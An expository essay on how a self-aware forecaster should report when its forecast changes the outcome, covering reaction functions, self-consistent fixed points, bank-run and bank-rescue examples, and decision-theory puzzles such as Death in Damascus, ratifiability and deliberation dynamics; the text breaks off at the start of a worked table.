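# What a self-aware predictor should output when no stable self-consistent answer exists

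## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A self-aware predictor is a forecaster that accounts for how its own output affects what it predicts. It may be a person, a central bank or a computer program. Weather forecasters can ignore this effect because their forecasts don't change the weather, but forecasts about prices, elections, traffic and banks lead some people to change their plans. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) revisits a classic case that the philosopher Roger Buck described in 1963. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, so the glut never comes. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. When a respected newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, savers withdraw their money, and a bank that might have survived fails.

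Philosophers have called forecasts that change what they forecast "reflexive predictions." Machine learning researchers usually call the effect *performativity*, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes as the causal influence of a prediction on its own target. The predictor must find an answer that will still be true after people have heard it. Sometimes there are several such answers, and sometimes there are none.

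### The reaction function

Suppose a predictor announces a probability p that an event will happen, such as the failure of a certain bank this month. The *reaction function* R(p) gives the true probability of the event once the forecast p is out. If nobody reacts, R is flat, because the event has the same chance whatever the predictor announces. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, R rises with p. If a higher forecast makes it less likely, as with the wheat glut, R falls as p rises.

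A forecast p is *self-consistent* when R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. For example, a forecast of 0.3 is self-consistent if the event has a 0.3 chance of happening after people react to the announcement. Such a forecast is also called "self-fulfilling", which suggests that it caused an event that would not otherwise have happened, but a correct forecast that everyone ignores is self-consistent too.

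*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) treats self-consistency as the standard of honesty for a forecaster whose forecasts can affect the outcome. In the paper's setup, the forecaster knows R but the audience does not. If R(p) may be far from p, a listener who hears "30%" can't tell whether the event's chance is 5% or 90% now that the forecast is out. If R(p) = p, the chance is 30%, and the listener can act on that number.

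The *baseline* is the probability of the event if the predictor says nothing. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) defines a prediction as reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the event from what it would otherwise have been. The baseline can differ from R(0), the probability after the predictor announces "no chance of failure", because savers may find that announcement soothing or suspicious. Reporting the baseline makes the predictor right only if the baseline happens to be self-consistent.

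A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasters by comparing their reported probabilities with what happened, and it gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. One common example is the squared penalty (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.25. This assumes that the report does not affect the probability of the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when it does, the report with the best expected score need not be self-consistent, even if a self-consistent report exists.

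A run of forecasts is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) describes calibration as the minimum anyone should ask of a probabilistic forecast. If a predictor faces the same R repeatedly and always announces p, the event happens in a share R(p) of the cases, so the forecasts are calibrated exactly when p is self-consistent, meaning R(p) = p.

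### Morgenstern's argument and the reply to it

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his argument, any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that would change the outcome and invalidate the forecast. He thought this problem was fundamental to forecasting social events but did not arise with natural events.

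A forecast that changes the outcome can still be correct, because the change may bring the outcome to exactly the value announced. Two 1954 papers made this precise. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon, who said he had learnt of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, studied election forecasts, where voters may switch to the predicted winner or rally to the predicted loser.

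Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster doesn't publish, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes their model, in which suppliers of a commodity decide how much to produce partly based on the published price forecast. The market equations then give the actual price as a function of the published one. A public forecast is correct if this function maps it to itself, and such a forecast exists as long as the function is continuous and the price stays within finite bounds.

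For a single probability, the proof needs only school calculus. Suppose R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the true probability. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the announced one. Then g(0) = R(0), which is at least 0 because R(0) is a probability, and g(1) = R(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no probability exceeds 1. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0, and therefore R(p) = p, for some p from 0 to 1.

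In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the true probability up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch that diagonal. For forecasts over three or more outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a deeper result from topology that the economists of 1954 used.

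Morgenstern's argument therefore fails as a proof of impossibility. But Grunberg and Modigliani went too far in concluding that social prediction is hard mostly for the same reasons as private prediction. Perdomo points out that the 1954 papers showed that a correct forecast exists but did not address how to find it. A forecaster who knows R can find it easily by repeatedly halving the interval and checking the sign of g, but forecasters rarely know R. In the price model, as Palacio-Vera observes, the forecaster has to know every equation of the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and each degree of belief yields a different correct forecast.

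Harel goes further and argues that R sometimes cannot even be defined, because people react creatively. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will strike the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer then invents one that can. In this example, R seems more unknown than undefined.

The forecaster does not know R, but R exists. Once the forecast was out, the engineer had some chance of success, and that chance determines R whether or not anyone could have calculated it.

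Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the 1954 question to a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### Three correct answers: the bank run

The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast and sets no upper limit. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run is

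R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so R(p) = p at those three values, and each is an accurate forecast if the newspaper prints it. If it prints "10%", most savers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%, but if it prints "90%", they rush to the counter and the chance is 90%. Accuracy alone gives the newspaper no reason to choose one over the other, although the savers and the bank would care a great deal.

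No forecast in this example is badly wrong. The largest error comes from announcing 0, when the true chance is 0.081. The formula does not cover how savers behave when no forecast is published, which is a separate fact about them.

R rises with p here (except for a negligible dip near zero) because savers copy one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Savers in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid traffic by not taking the road they expect others to take are hermits. If hermits make R fall throughout and R is continuous, then R(p) − p also falls and can cross zero only once, so there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. Several can exist only if R rises somewhere, as it can with trackers.

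### No correct answer: the bank rescue

Now suppose a regulator watches the forecasts. If the announced probability of failure exceeds 1/2, the regulator rescues the bank and it survives. Otherwise the regulator stays out and the bank fails. So R(p) = 1 for p at most 1/2, and R(p) = 0 for p above 1/2.

No forecast of the bank's failure is self-consistent. If the forecast probability is at most 1/2, there is no rescue and the bank fails, whereas a higher forecast prompts a rescue and the bank survives. The least inaccurate forecast is 1/2, which is still off by 1/2. The baseline, meaning the probability of failure if no forecast is made, is 1 because there would be no rescue. A predictor can therefore be certain that the bank is going to fail, but announcing this would prompt the rescue that prevents the failure.

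The rescue scenario adds a story to an abstract example that Perdomo and three colleagues published in 2020. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates that example. The table gives both reaction functions at a few forecasts.

| Forecast p | Bank run, R(p) | Bank rescue, R(p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.081 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 1 |
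| 0.5 | 0.476 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0 |

The theorem does not apply to the rescue because R jumps. Such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, so pupils just below that level are more likely to graduate than pupils just above it. Harel gives the example of shops that charge $39.99 because many customers balk at $40.

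If R never falls as the forecast rises, a self-consistent forecast exists however many jumps R has. Let s be the least upper bound of all forecasts p with R(p) ≥ p. For each such p, R(s) ≥ R(p) ≥ p, so R(s) ≥ s. Applying R to both sides gives R(R(s)) ≥ R(s), so R(s) is also one of these forecasts and cannot exceed s. Hence R(s) = s. A self-consistent forecast can be missing only when R drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, as it does when a warning sets off a rescue.

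A real regulator might not have so sharp a threshold. Suppose the chance of a rescue rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.49 to 0.51. Then R is continuous, so the theorem applies, and 0.5 is self-consistent. I think a gradual response like this does restore a self-consistent forecast, but a delicate one, as explained below.

### Too few answers to choose from

A continuous reaction function does not guarantee a self-consistent forecast when the predictor can answer only yes or no. Suppose that after a forecast p, the event's probability becomes R(p) = 1 − p. This function is continuous, and a forecast of 1/2 is self-consistent. But if the predictor can forecast only 1 ("it will happen") or 0 ("it will not"), both answers are false, because forecasting 1 prevents the event and forecasting 0 makes it happen.

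Rounding also restricts what a predictor can publish, but it sacrifices only a little accuracy, whereas a yes-or-no format can sacrifice all of it. Harel reports an argument that the theorem does not apply to election forecasts because newspapers print 43% where the calculation gave 42.8752%. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is 90% minus the forecast share, so that 45% is the correct forecast. A pollster who publishes only multiples of ten cannot be right, since a forecast of 40% produces 50% and a forecast of 50% produces 40%. With a reaction of this slope, publishing to the nearest whole point reduces the unavoidable error to at most one point.

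A related argument in Harel concerns small electorates. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary continuously. This is an obstacle to forecasting the share exactly, but not to forecasting the probability that the candidate wins, which can take any value between 0 and 1 however few the voters.

### Devices built to do the opposite

The simplest way to defeat a forecast is to build a device that does the opposite of what it is told it will do. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if it is fed the prediction "green" and green if it is fed "red". A beginner could write the program, yet no prediction fed to the box can be correct.

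Philosophers have argued over whether such devices threaten determinism, the doctrine that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. If determinism is true, it seems that a predictor with enough knowledge and computing power should be able to say which light will flash.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, offered a version in which the predictor need not announce anything. A chooser wants above all to falsify the prediction, has all the information the predictor has, and can work out its consequences before choosing. If that information correctly implied that the chooser would take option A, the chooser would work this out without being told and take something else. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven did not conclude that human choices lack causes. On his view, determinism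 means that we can explain a choice afterwards, and his proof refutes only the view that it means we could always have inferred the choice beforehand.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson show that this proof has a hidden premise: the chooser has time to duplicate the predictor's calculation, and the predictor has time to finish a calculation that covers what the chooser will compute. The more computing either one does, the more the other needs to do. There may be a predictor powerful enough to predict any given chooser, and a chooser powerful enough to escape any given predictor, but no pair in which both finish. Assuming a chooser with no computing limit does not rescue the proof, because if neither side ever finishes, the chooser has to calculate forever.

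Their objection is good against secret predictions but, as they acknowledge, does not apply to announced ones. Ismael's box receives the prediction and does the opposite. The predictor has no calculation to duplicate, so extra computing power does not help it.

Ismael dissolves the puzzle about determinism differently. Determinism links the *total* state of the world at one time to its later states, and no predictor inside the world can have the total state. However many past events it has recorded, an unrecorded one could still change the result. Special relativity strengthens the argument, because some of the events that determine what happens a moment from now could not yet have influenced the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers likewise separate prediction by a system embedded in the universe from prediction by an observer outside it. So determinism does not imply that a perfect predictor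 could exist inside the world, and the box does not refute determinism.

This verdict seems right, but it doesn't solve the forecaster's practical problem. A bystander who sees "green" go into the box can predict red with complete confidence. Only the predictor whose answer goes into the box has no correct answer to give, however much it knows about the wiring.

Statistical predictions are somewhat harder to defeat than definite ones, though Scriven thought they were just as easy. His chooser, told that he will pick from the first half of the options r% of the time, picks from it (100 − r)% of the time. But at r = 50 the prediction comes true. A chooser can defeat every probability only if his behaviour changes abruptly at some point as the predicted probability varies, as the regulator's does in the bank rescue. The regulator isn't trying to prove anyone wrong, but the effect on the forecast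 is the same.

For the opposite kind of question, any answer is correct. Ismael imagines asking a predictor what answer is about to appear on its own display. Here the reaction function is R(p) = p for every p, so accuracy does not constrain the answer.

### Two meanings of "stable"

A forecast is stable in one sense if it is self-consistent, meaning that it is true once announced. This is close to *performative stability* in machine learning, which means that no alternative forecast or model would do better on the outcomes that this one has brought about. For a single probability under the squared penalty, the two conditions are equivalent. Once p is announced, the event has probability R(p), so the best report is R(p). Therefore p is performatively stable exactly when p = R(p).

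A forecast can also be stable in the sense that forecasters return to it after a small disturbance. Suppose that in the bank run the newspaper means to print 0.1 but prints 0.12. The true chance of a run becomes about 0.109, so correcting the figure to match moves it back towards 0.1. If the newspaper means to print 0.6 but prints 0.62, the true chance becomes about 0.624, and correcting the figure moves it further from 0.6. Both 0.1 and 0.6 are true once announced, but 0.1 is *attracting*, meaning that repeated correction from nearby leads back to it, and 0.6 is *repelling*.

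The softened version of the bank rescue shows that a forecast can be self-consistent without being stable. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, but if the predictor mistakenly forecasts 0.501, the chance of failure falls to 0.45. If it then corrects its forecast to 0.45, that is too low for the regulator ever to act, so the bank is certain to fail.

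## Choices that look wrong once made

Whatever number the newspaper prints in the bank rescue, a different number would have been more accurate. Philosophers have studied choices like this, where deciding on any option gives the chooser a reason to prefer another, since the 1970s. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use the term *decision dependence* for the idea that what people ought to do, in light of their beliefs, can depend on what they believe they will do. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but most suit a traveller choosing a city better than a forecaster choosing a number.

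### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known example in 1978, adapting an old story. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows how Death works. Death fills in an appointment book weeks in advance, using highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book has the right city. The book already has an entry for the man tomorrow. If surviving is worth 10 to him and dying is worth 0, his payoffs are:

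| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they would bring about. The chooser lists the possible states of the world that his act cannot affect, which here are the two places Death might be, and averages each act's payoffs using his present probabilities for those states. If q is the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo, going there has an expected utility of 10(1 − q) and staying in Damascus has one of 10q. So he should choose the city where he thinks Death is less likely to be.

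Suppose he starts with q = 0.3. Aleppo is then worth 7 and Damascus 3, so he decides on Aleppo. But his decision is evidence about what Death predicted. If Death's predictions are right 99% of the time, q rises to 0.99, which makes Aleppo worth 0.1 and Damascus 9.9. If he then switches to Damascus, the two values swap.

The main rival theory, *evidential decision theory*, ranks acts by their expected value, using for each act the probabilities that hold given that the man takes it. Both cities are then worth 0.1, so he may go to either.

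### Ratifiability

Many philosophers reject the evidential theory because of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor lets someone take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. On the evidential theory, the person should take only the closed box, because doing so would be strong evidence that it contains $1 million. Most decision theorists would take both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

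Richard Jeffrey, whose system underlies the evidential theory, came to agree with them and looked for a remedy within his system. In 1983 he suggested choosing an act that will still look best once the decision has been made, which he called a *ratifiable* act (Halpern, 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*).

He gave no formal definition, but Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, sets out one that others had also used. Let U(B | A) be the expected utility of act B, calculated with the probabilities the chooser would have after learning that they will do A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least U(B | A) for every alternative B.

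In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, someone who decides to take only the closed box expects $990,000 but, given that decision, would expect $991,000 from taking both. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. Someone who decides to take both expects $11,000 and would expect $10,000 from the closed box alone, so taking both is ratifiable.

In Death in Damascus, each act looks worse than the other once we suppose the man chooses it. If we suppose he goes to Aleppo, going is worth 0.1 and staying would be worth 9.9. If we suppose he stays, the figures are reversed.

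Halpern points out that the definition of ratifiability needs only the probability of each state given each act. It doesn't require the man to assign probabilities to his own acts while deliberating about them, which some philosophers deny people can do. Their objection would be serious for calculations that start from his opinion about where he will go.

### Forecasts as acts

For a self-aware predictor, the reaction function R gives these conditional probabilities. We can treat each forecast as an act and its squared penalty as the payoff, with lower penalties better. Once a forecast p is announced, the best report is R(p), as explained above, so the ratifiable forecasts are the self-consistent ones.

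In the bank rescue, no forecast is ratifiable. If the newspaper prints 1/2 or less, the bank fails and a forecast of 1 would have been perfect for that outcome, while if it prints anything higher, the bank survives and 0 would have been perfect. But if the newspaper had printed 1, the bank would have survived and the newspaper would have received the maximum penalty of 1.

In the bank run, the only ratifiable forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecast 0.6 is ratifiable even though it is repelling, because ratifiability doesn't depend on what would happen if the published forecast were slightly off.

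The analogy with Death in Damascus needs adjusting, however, because Skyrms's definition is for states that the act does not influence. Death wrote his entry weeks ago, whereas the regulator acts because of the forecast. If the newspaper counted this influence, it would compare forecasts by the scores they would actually receive, and a forecast of 1 would no longer look perfect. The ratifiability test is instead whether a forecast fits the world it has helped to produce, which is what its readers want to know.

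The two cases match if the regulator has a copy of the newspaper's forecasting program, runs it the night before publication, and decides then whether to rescue the bank. The published forecast no longer influences anything, and the regulator is in Death's position. The bank still fails exactly when the forecast is at most 1/2.

### Treating the case as a dilemma

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, holds that a rational choice must be ratifiable and that people should choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility. He calls cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them. One could also conclude that every option is irrational, which would make the situation a rational dilemma. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, adds the possibility that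 it is indeterminate which options are permissible.

Skyrms proves a result that helps explain why these cases seem paradoxical. If a woman knows that she will maximise expected utility, and also knows which act she would choose in a tie, she must be certain to choose a ratifiable act. If there is no such act, nobody can have this self-knowledge. In the same way, the newspaper in the bank rescue can't know both which number it will print and that this number will be its honest probability, because knowing the number would change the probability.

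Calling the situation a dilemma doesn't help the predictor choose a forecast, though, and some unratifiable options are much worse than others. In the bank rescue, forecasts of 0 and 1/2 are both unratifiable, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

Schwarz makes a similar point about the traveller. Suppose Death predicts firm decisions correctly 60% of the time, but always foresees where undecided people will end up. A firm decision for either city then gives the traveller a 40% chance of survival, while staying undecided gives him none. He surely has reason to make one of these decisions, even though neither is ratifiable.

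### Acting on present beliefs

A second view is that people should do whatever has the highest expected utility by their current beliefs, even if they expect to regret it. Skyrms suggests this for someone who recognises that no option is ratifiable. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) defends a general version, which he calls the Simple Response.

In an example from Andy Egan, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. She is a good shot, but she knows of a brain lesion that causes both attempted murder and bad aim. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a version with numbers. Hitting the rival is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Her initial probability of having the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. Given that she shoots, the probability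 rises to 0.75, and shooting is worth −5.

Egan argues that causal decision theory wrongly recommends that Mary shoot. Armendt replies that this advice is based on her initial beliefs, and that Egan applies it after they have changed. Once Mary expects to miss, the theory recommends not shooting. If she then becomes confident that she won't shoot, it again recommends shooting. Each recommendation is right for the beliefs she has at the time.

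Joyce objects that one should evaluate acts by current beliefs but should not always act on the evaluation. Before acting, a rational person uses any relevant information that is freely available, including information about what she is inclined to do. She should keep deliberating until she learns nothing new from her own inclinations. In examples like Mary's, her options then have equal expected utility, and she may pick either. Armendt thinks this is often good advice, but he points out that deliberation takes time and that someone who has to stop early should still do what looks best. He also recommends that people who recognise this sort of problem "just pick".

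On both accounts, an act can be rational even if the chooser knows she will regret it. Joyce distinguishes a strong rule against such acts from a weak one that forbids them only when some alternative would bring no regret. The weak rule forbids nothing in Death in Damascus, since the man will regret either choice. Halpern also accepts some regret as a consequence of choosing correctly.

This is a reasonable defence of the traveller, but it works less well for a forecaster. Suppose the newspaper thinks the bank has a 0.8 chance of failing. The best report by its current beliefs is 0.8, yet it knows before printing that the bank will be rescued if it prints 0.8. If it prints 0.8 anyway, it knowingly misinforms its readers. The traveller isn't telling anyone where Death is by choosing a city.

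The advice to "just pick" doesn't help the newspaper either. The man can pick either city when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in each, because the two choices are then equally good. Under the squared penalty, a forecaster who may report any probability never faces such a tie, because each belief has exactly one best report. If the newspaper thinks a rescue is as likely as not, its best report is 1/2, but failure is certain if it reports 1/2.

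### Tossing a coin

Harper's solution to Death in Damascus is to add options. Suppose the man can let a fair coin choose his city, and Death can predict that he will toss it but not how it will land. Given that he tosses the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Tossing the coin and going straight to either city then all have an expected value of 5, so tossing the coin is ratifiable.

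Halpern proves that this works for any finite list of options, under two conditions. First, randomising must not itself change the payoff, so its payoff in each state is the weighted average of the payoffs of the acts it might select. Second, randomising must give no evidence about the state beyond what those acts give. If someone randomises between A and B, the probability of each state must be the corresponding weighted average of its probabilities given A and given B. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's, much as proofs that games have equilibria do.

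Each condition can fail. Harper could call a charge for randomising pathological, but Halpern does not, because randomising takes mental effort. To show how the evidence condition can fail, Halpern imagines a red box and a blue box, and a predictor that puts $1,000 in the one it expects the chooser to leave. A fair coin is the only ratifiable choice. But if the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees any randomising, anyone about to toss a coin should take the red box instead.

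Joyce finds the same obstacle in the shooting example. If the shooter lets a chance device unrelated to the lesion decide, her probability of having the lesion stays at 0.3. Shooting outright is still worth 4 and refraining 0, so every mixture is worth less than shooting. Under Halpern's evidence condition, the probability of the lesion would instead rise with the chance of shooting. It would reach 1/2 when the chance of shooting was 60%, and shooting and refraining would then tie.

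A related proposal requires no coin flip because it treats being torn between options as itself a "mixed" decision. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) argues that in many cases this proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities.

Harper's solution works only if Death cannot foresee how the coin lands. A regulator who reads the newspaper sees the number it drew, so randomising can help the forecaster only under further conditions.

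### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) uses the coin to argue against causal decision theory. For a small fee, a merchant offers the man a toss that Death cannot predict. Death can predict where the man will go if he chooses for himself, so without the coin the man will almost certainly die. With it, he has an even chance of surviving. Ahmed compares this to high-stakes hide-and-seek, which you would rather play against someone who can't predict where you will hide.

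The evidential theory values the coin at 5 − d and either city at close to 0, so it recommends the coin. But under causal decision theory, the man should never buy it. Lu reconstructs the proof in *On Dicing with Death*. If the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo is q, then Aleppo is worth 10(1 − q) and the other city is worth 10q. These values average 5 whatever q is, so at least one city is worth 5 or more, which is better than the coin's 5 − d.

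Buying the coin is not ratifiable either. If the man buys it, Death is equally likely to be in each city, so going straight to one of them would offer the same chance of survival without the fee. Any fee, however small, violates Halpern's first condition.

Wolfgang Schwarz replies in a blog post that is also called *Dicing with death*. A causal decision theorist who thinks the problem through can't settle on either city, so he ends up evenly undecided. Something other than deliberation must then break the tie, and to him its result looks like chance. Whether this is worse than buying the coin depends on what Death can predict. Schwarz works through four cases and gives the average payoffs, which appear here with certain death counted as 0:

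| What Death can predict | Causal theorist, undecided | Evidential theorist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d, if he buys the coin |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal theorist does better in the first two cases, but Ahmed's story is the third. Schwarz argues that in this case causal decision theory doesn't really recommend indecision. An undecided man is sure to die, but by his current beliefs, going directly to either city would give him an even chance of surviving. So indecision is unstable too, and no decision or state of indecision passes the test.

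Schwarz admits this is awkward but argues that the coin is less appealing than it looks. Suppose the man must give up both his arms for it. On the evidential theory, he should still do so if he would rather live without arms than die. Yet someone confident that he was about to give up his arms would see that he could keep them and go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival.

This reply shows that causal decision theory need not give the wrong answer in Ahmed's case, but it leaves the man with no right answer. Schwarz suggests that one could still rank unstable states by their own expected utility. Deciding to toss the coin, which is the choice Ahmed wanted, would then rank highest.

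Lu goes further and argues that refusing the coin may be correct. Lu's reason is that the story needs to explain how Death can predict every choice but not the coin, and buying the coin looks less obviously right once one tries to explain this. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by contrast, treats Ahmed's case as a real counterexample and proposes *functional decision theory*, in which agents choose as if they were determining the output of their decision procedure wherever it occurs, including in Death's model of them.

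### When one option is less bad

Death in Damascus is symmetrical, so choosing arbitrarily seems harmless. The positions come apart when the man has a reason to prefer one city. In a version from *Tournament Decision Theory*, his friends and family live in Aleppo, and his payoffs are:

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

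Most people would say that he should stay in Aleppo, because if Death is going to find him anyway, he may as well die among friends. Staying is also better on the evidential theory, by 100 to 0. But neither city is ratifiable, so a strict ratifiability rule forbids both, while a rule that lifts the requirement in such cases allows either. If he deliberates until the options tie, he ends up with a 55% probability of staying and a 45% probability of crossing the desert to die alone, since 1,100 − 1,000a = 1,000a when a, the probability of staying, is 0.55.

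The right odds for a coin also become less clear. Harper values death at −100 and survival at 0, adds 5 to both outcomes of staying in Damascus, and still recommends a fair coin. A fair coin makes sense if Death is an opponent who would exploit any bias. If Death's chance of being in each city instead matches the man's odds of going there, the two options have equal expected value when he stays with probability 0.525.

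Some recent proposals make ratifiability a matter of degree. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* recommends choosing acts that give good news about how much they *improve* the world, and ignoring news about how good the world already was. In his version of Death in Damascus, Death is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus and 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. Survival is again worth 10. If the man goes to Aleppo, that choice is worth 4 and Damascus would have been worth 6, a shortfall of 2. If he goes to Damascus, that choice is worth 1 and Aleppo would have been worth 9, a shortfall of 8. Neither act is ratifiable, but Aleppo comes much closer. The same measure favours staying with friends and family in the earlier example, where staying has a shortfall of 900 and the alternative has one of 1,100.

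The measure doesn't always match intuition. With Joyce's numbers for the shooting example, shooting falls short by 5. Refraining falls short by 7.5, because the probability of the lesion given that she refrains is only 0.125. The measure therefore favours shooting, which Egan considers clearly irrational.

An unratifiable act can also lead to a better outcome than a ratifiable one. Schwarz describes a choice between Aleppo, Damascus and Homs, where the agent would be tortured. The god Dionysos has predicted the choice. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, going to the predicted city is worth −1, going to the other is worth 0, and going to Homs is worth −10. If he predicted Homs, he will release poison gas in Aleppo and Damascus, so going to either is worth −25 and going to Homs is worth −20. Homs is the only ratifiable choice, but it leads to about −20 when −1 was available.

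In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow favours Aleppo or Damascus. If the man chooses either city, he does 9 better than he would have done in Homs. If he chooses Homs, he does only 5 better than he would have done elsewhere. A predictor that must always give a self-consistent forecast could face a similar problem if its only self-consistent forecast were one of panic.

In the bank rescue, Gallow's measure ranks a forecast of 1/2 first. Under the squared penalty, the shortfall of a forecast p against its best rival is (p − R(p))², which is 1/4 at p = 1/2 and larger everywhere else. A forecast of 1/2 also wins every head-to-head comparison. This matters because choices among three or more options raise special difficulties for such theories, and *Tournament Decision Theory* responds by comparing options in pairs. But a forecast of 1/2 is still badly wrong, because the bank is then certain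 to fail. The measure identifies the best number to print if the newspaper must print one, but it gives the newspaper no reason to think readers should believe that number.

### A forecaster can decline to choose a number

The man has to be in one city or the other tomorrow, so a theory that rejects both doesn't help him. The newspaper doesn't have to print a forecast. If it prints nothing, the bank fails, and the newspaper has said nothing false, though it has withheld something it knew. It could also explain that the bank will fail if the forecast is at most 1/2 and survive if the forecast is higher. That statement stays true after the regulator reads it.

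## Deliberation that settles, cycles or depends on where it starts

A forecaster who knows how people will react can test a forecast before publishing it. She picks a number, works out what the true probability would be if she announced it, corrects the number and tries again. Philosophers have studied a similar process in people who face choices like the one in Death in Damascus. The starting point and the size of the corrections can affect whether the process reaches an answer, and which one.

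### Skyrms's model

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) treats deliberation as a way of gaining information. A deliberator has a probability for each act she might end up doing. These probabilities affect her other beliefs, as when leaning towards Aleppo makes the man think that Death is there. She calculates the expected utility of each act, then averages these utilities, weighting each by her probability of doing that act, to get the utility of the *status quo*. She moves some probability towards the acts that have higher expected utility than the status quo and repeats the calculation. She has reached an equilibrium when another round wouldn't change her probabilities.

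Many rules for moving the probability would do. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives Skyrms's two conditions for a rule that "seeks the good". It may raise an act's probability only if the act beats the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all the acts that do. An online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), uses one such rule, called Nash dynamics:

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + the sum of Cov over all acts)

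Here P(A) is the current probability of act A, and P′(A) is its probability after the next step. Cov(A), the "covetability" of A, is the amount by which A's utility exceeds that of the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. A larger constant k means more cautious deliberation, with smaller steps.

Suppose that survival is worth 10 to the man in Damascus and death 0, and that Death always predicts correctly. The man's probability that Death is in Aleppo then equals his probability of going there. If both start at 0.9, going to Aleppo is worth 1 and going to Damascus is worth 9, so the status quo is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Only Damascus is worth more, by 7.2. With k = 20, his probability of going to Aleppo falls to (20 × 0.9)/(20 + 7.2), or about 0.66.

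| Round | Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Status quo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.900 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 1.80 |
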